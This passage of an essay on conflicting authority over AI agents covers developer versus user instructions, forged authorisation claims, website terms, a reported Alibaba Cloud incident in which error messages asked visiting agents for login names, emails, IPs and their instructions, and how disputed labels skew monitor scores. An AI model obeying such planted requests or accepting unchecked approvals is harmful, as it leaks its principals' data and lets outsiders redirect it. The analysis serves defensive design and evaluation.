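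OpenAI ranked the developer above the user in that version, but told the model not to quietly apply a developer's instructions in a way that misleads the user. It made an exception for instructions the developer had marked confidential, though even then the model should normally refuse to answer rather than lie. Anthropic's constitution lets a business restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against users' basic interests. A merchant and a builder could argue indefinitely about whether a hidden discount crosses that line, and a monitor couldn't score the conversation without one of their answers.

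A different problem arises when a message claims an authorisation that the assistant can't check. An e-mail might state that the finance director has approved a new bank account for the merchant. A strict rule ignores the claim and delays every honest change of account. A permissive rule accepts it, so a fraudster only has to add a sentence about the director. Which error matters more depends on the stakes. If a share *q* of such claims are false, a false one costs *L*, and a check that always exposes it costs *c*, then checking pays when

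*qL* > *c*

The company needs different rules for when to phone and check a claimed approval, because some mistakes cost more than others. A call costs £2.50. If a false claim could lose the company £8,200, it should call when more than about one claim in 3,300 is false. If the claimed approval only moves a delivery to another day, and a mistake would cost £5 to put right, calling is worthwhile only when more than half of the claims are false.

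Anthropic's constitution says that if another agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and check consequential approvals against other information. Newer models do not necessarily do this better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Yet Fable 5.1 was more resistant than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark. A company that chose between them using the benchmark would get a model that resists familiar attacks better but accepts claimed approvals more readily.

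The question also arises with websites, whose owners may set terms for automated visitors, such as a limit on requests or a ban on copying prices. The assistant reads these terms in a tool result, where a planted instruction could also appear. If it ignores all outside text, it may break terms that its company would want to respect, and the site may block the company. But if it obeys whatever a site calls its terms, anyone who can write on the page can control it. To avoid both problems, the assistant could follow the 2025 Spec, in which OpenAI asks the model to consider third parties' plausible preferences when it interprets its principals' instructions, without giving those third parties any authority. On this view, the assistant would obey a request limit because its company would presumably want it to. It would have no such reason to hand over the company's data if a site demanded it,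 because wanting to be a considerate visitor does not imply wanting to share data.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

In early December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud had demanded data from the developer's AI agent. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent had been making ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when some of them began to return errors addressed to the agent. The errors asked for the computer's login name, the e-mail address the developer used for code changes, the public IP address and the code repository's address. They also asked which agent and model were running, what task and instructions the agent had, and which tools it could use. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the message threatened to refuse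 the request and offered a way to unlock further ones in return for the data.

Alibaba Cloud acknowledged sending the prompts. It said the agent's frequent calls had triggered a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. The developer supplied no information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had. The company's explanation remains partly unclear, because the developer later got the same response to a single request that carried the tool's identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce the response.

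Alibaba Cloud's case is partly reasonable. It owns the servers, it may refuse to serve anyone who overloads them, and it needs some information about the caller to tell abuse from ordinary use. Banks also ask for identification, but they ask the customer directly. Alibaba Cloud asked software acting for the customer, in an error message the customer might never read, and much of the information it requested had little to do with the rate of requests.

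The prompts were an attack under the definition of redirection used here, whatever the motive, because an outsider tried to give the agent a goal that its principals had not set. A service that states a condition and refuses customers who don't meet it is not attacking the agent, because the customer still decides whether to comply. If Alibaba Cloud had returned an error requiring automated clients to register before making more requests, the agent could have reported this to the developer and stopped. It becomes an attack when the company tries to get the data from the agent before the developer has had a chance to refuse.

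Most monitors would not need to determine whether Alibaba Cloud was fighting abuse or gathering intelligence. A monitor that checks actions would block the upload because nobody had asked the agent to upload its instructions. The decision would be harder if the message had asked only for the agent's name and version. Many developers would have been happy to share these, but a detector trained to flag any directive in a tool result would still have raised an alarm.

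### Permissions or judgement

One response is to settle these disputes outside the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the authenticated user may do, and that a person approve all payments, data exports and access changes. An e-mail about the finance director's approval would then have no effect, however convincing, because approval would count only if the director had entered it after logging in. Auditors could also read and test the rules in advance, which they can't do with a model's judgement.

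The Alibaba Cloud case shows that checking identity alone settles little. The developer confirmed that the responses carried a valid certificate for the company's own domain, so a check of the sender would have passed. Defenders of this position can reply that permissions must accompany identity, and that permission to answer a query doesn't include permission to collect the developer's e-mail address. That reply works well for data uploads but less well for the damaged timber, where the clerk has permission to pay, the merchant is the right recipient and both amounts are within the limit. A rule strict enough to catch the wrong amount would have to anticipate every legitimate amendment or send each one to a person. The business usually writes the permissions too, so it settles its conflicts with users in its own favour in advance.

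The other position starts from the fact that rules don't cover every situation. An assistant that followed its instructions literally would pay for the damaged timber, for example. OpenAI gives this limit of rules as a reason for its October revision, and argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions to exercise good judgement where instructions leave gaps. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in exactly the cases its users did not anticipate.

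But attackers also try to manipulate a model's judgement. A model that will depart from an instruction for a good reason may also depart from it for a convincing false one. Even without an attacker, misjudged consent explained most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. A model may also overrule its principals with good intentions. OpenAI's new Spec warns against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants, and says they should raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which models should not pursue autonomously.

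OpenAI can answer the danger of manipulation by citing a rule in its 2025 Spec that lower-ranked text must not influence how the model interprets higher-ranked instructions. This helps only if the model knows which text is lower-ranked, and Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its label. Better models may overcome that weakness, but even they would lack the evidence to tell a forged approval from an honest one if the two were worded identically and the assistant had no way to contact the director.

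The case for outside permissions therefore seems much stronger than the case for the assistant's own judgement when someone claims authorisation or when the company can't reverse an action. Judgement is harder to replace when the assistant has to interpret a request, decide whether a colleague's e-mail is relevant to it, or notice that a website's owner would object. If the assistant makes these decisions within limits it can't change, a mistake costs the company the £2,000 it paid for damaged timber, which it can try to recover, rather than all the money in its account.

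### When observers share a forecast but not a verdict

Disputed authority also affects what a forecast of failures means. Suppose two assistants each process 100 invoices that a colleague has genuinely amended by e-mail and another 100 that contain a planted instruction. The numbers in the table are invented, and two observers agree on every number in the first two rows.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
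|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' amendments followed | 80 | 10 |
| Planted instructions followed | 1 | 5 |
| Failures if only the clerk may change a request | 81 | 15 |
| Failures if colleagues may amend it | 21 | 95 |

An observer who thinks that only the clerk may change a request counts the 80 amendments that A accepted as failures and prefers B. An observer who would let colleagues amend it instead counts the amendments that each agent ignored, 20 for A and 90 for B, and prefers A. More reruns would make the first two rows more precise but would not reduce the observers' disagreement.

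A monitor's score also depends on whose labels are used. If two observers give opposite labels to every disputed session, a monitor with an AUC of 0.9 on those sessions under one observer's labels has an AUC of 0.1 under the other's. A smaller change in definition can also alter the results. Gong and colleagues found that the ranking of their seven models changed when they counted harmful outcomes instead of incorrect ones.

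Testers can separate the two questions by publishing how often an agent takes each action and the rule they used to classify some actions as failures. A reader with a different rule can then recount. A company can also agree on the rule beforehand. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI describes a written scope of autonomy, which lists the tools the agent may use, the most it may spend, and when it must stop or ask. If the payments assistant's scope states that purchasing staff may lower an amount but not raise it, the clerk and the colleague have nothing left to dispute about the timber. But the scope binds only the people who agreed to it. A website owner who wants no automated visitors has not agreed to it, and may regard a visit as a trespass even if the company records it as a completed task.
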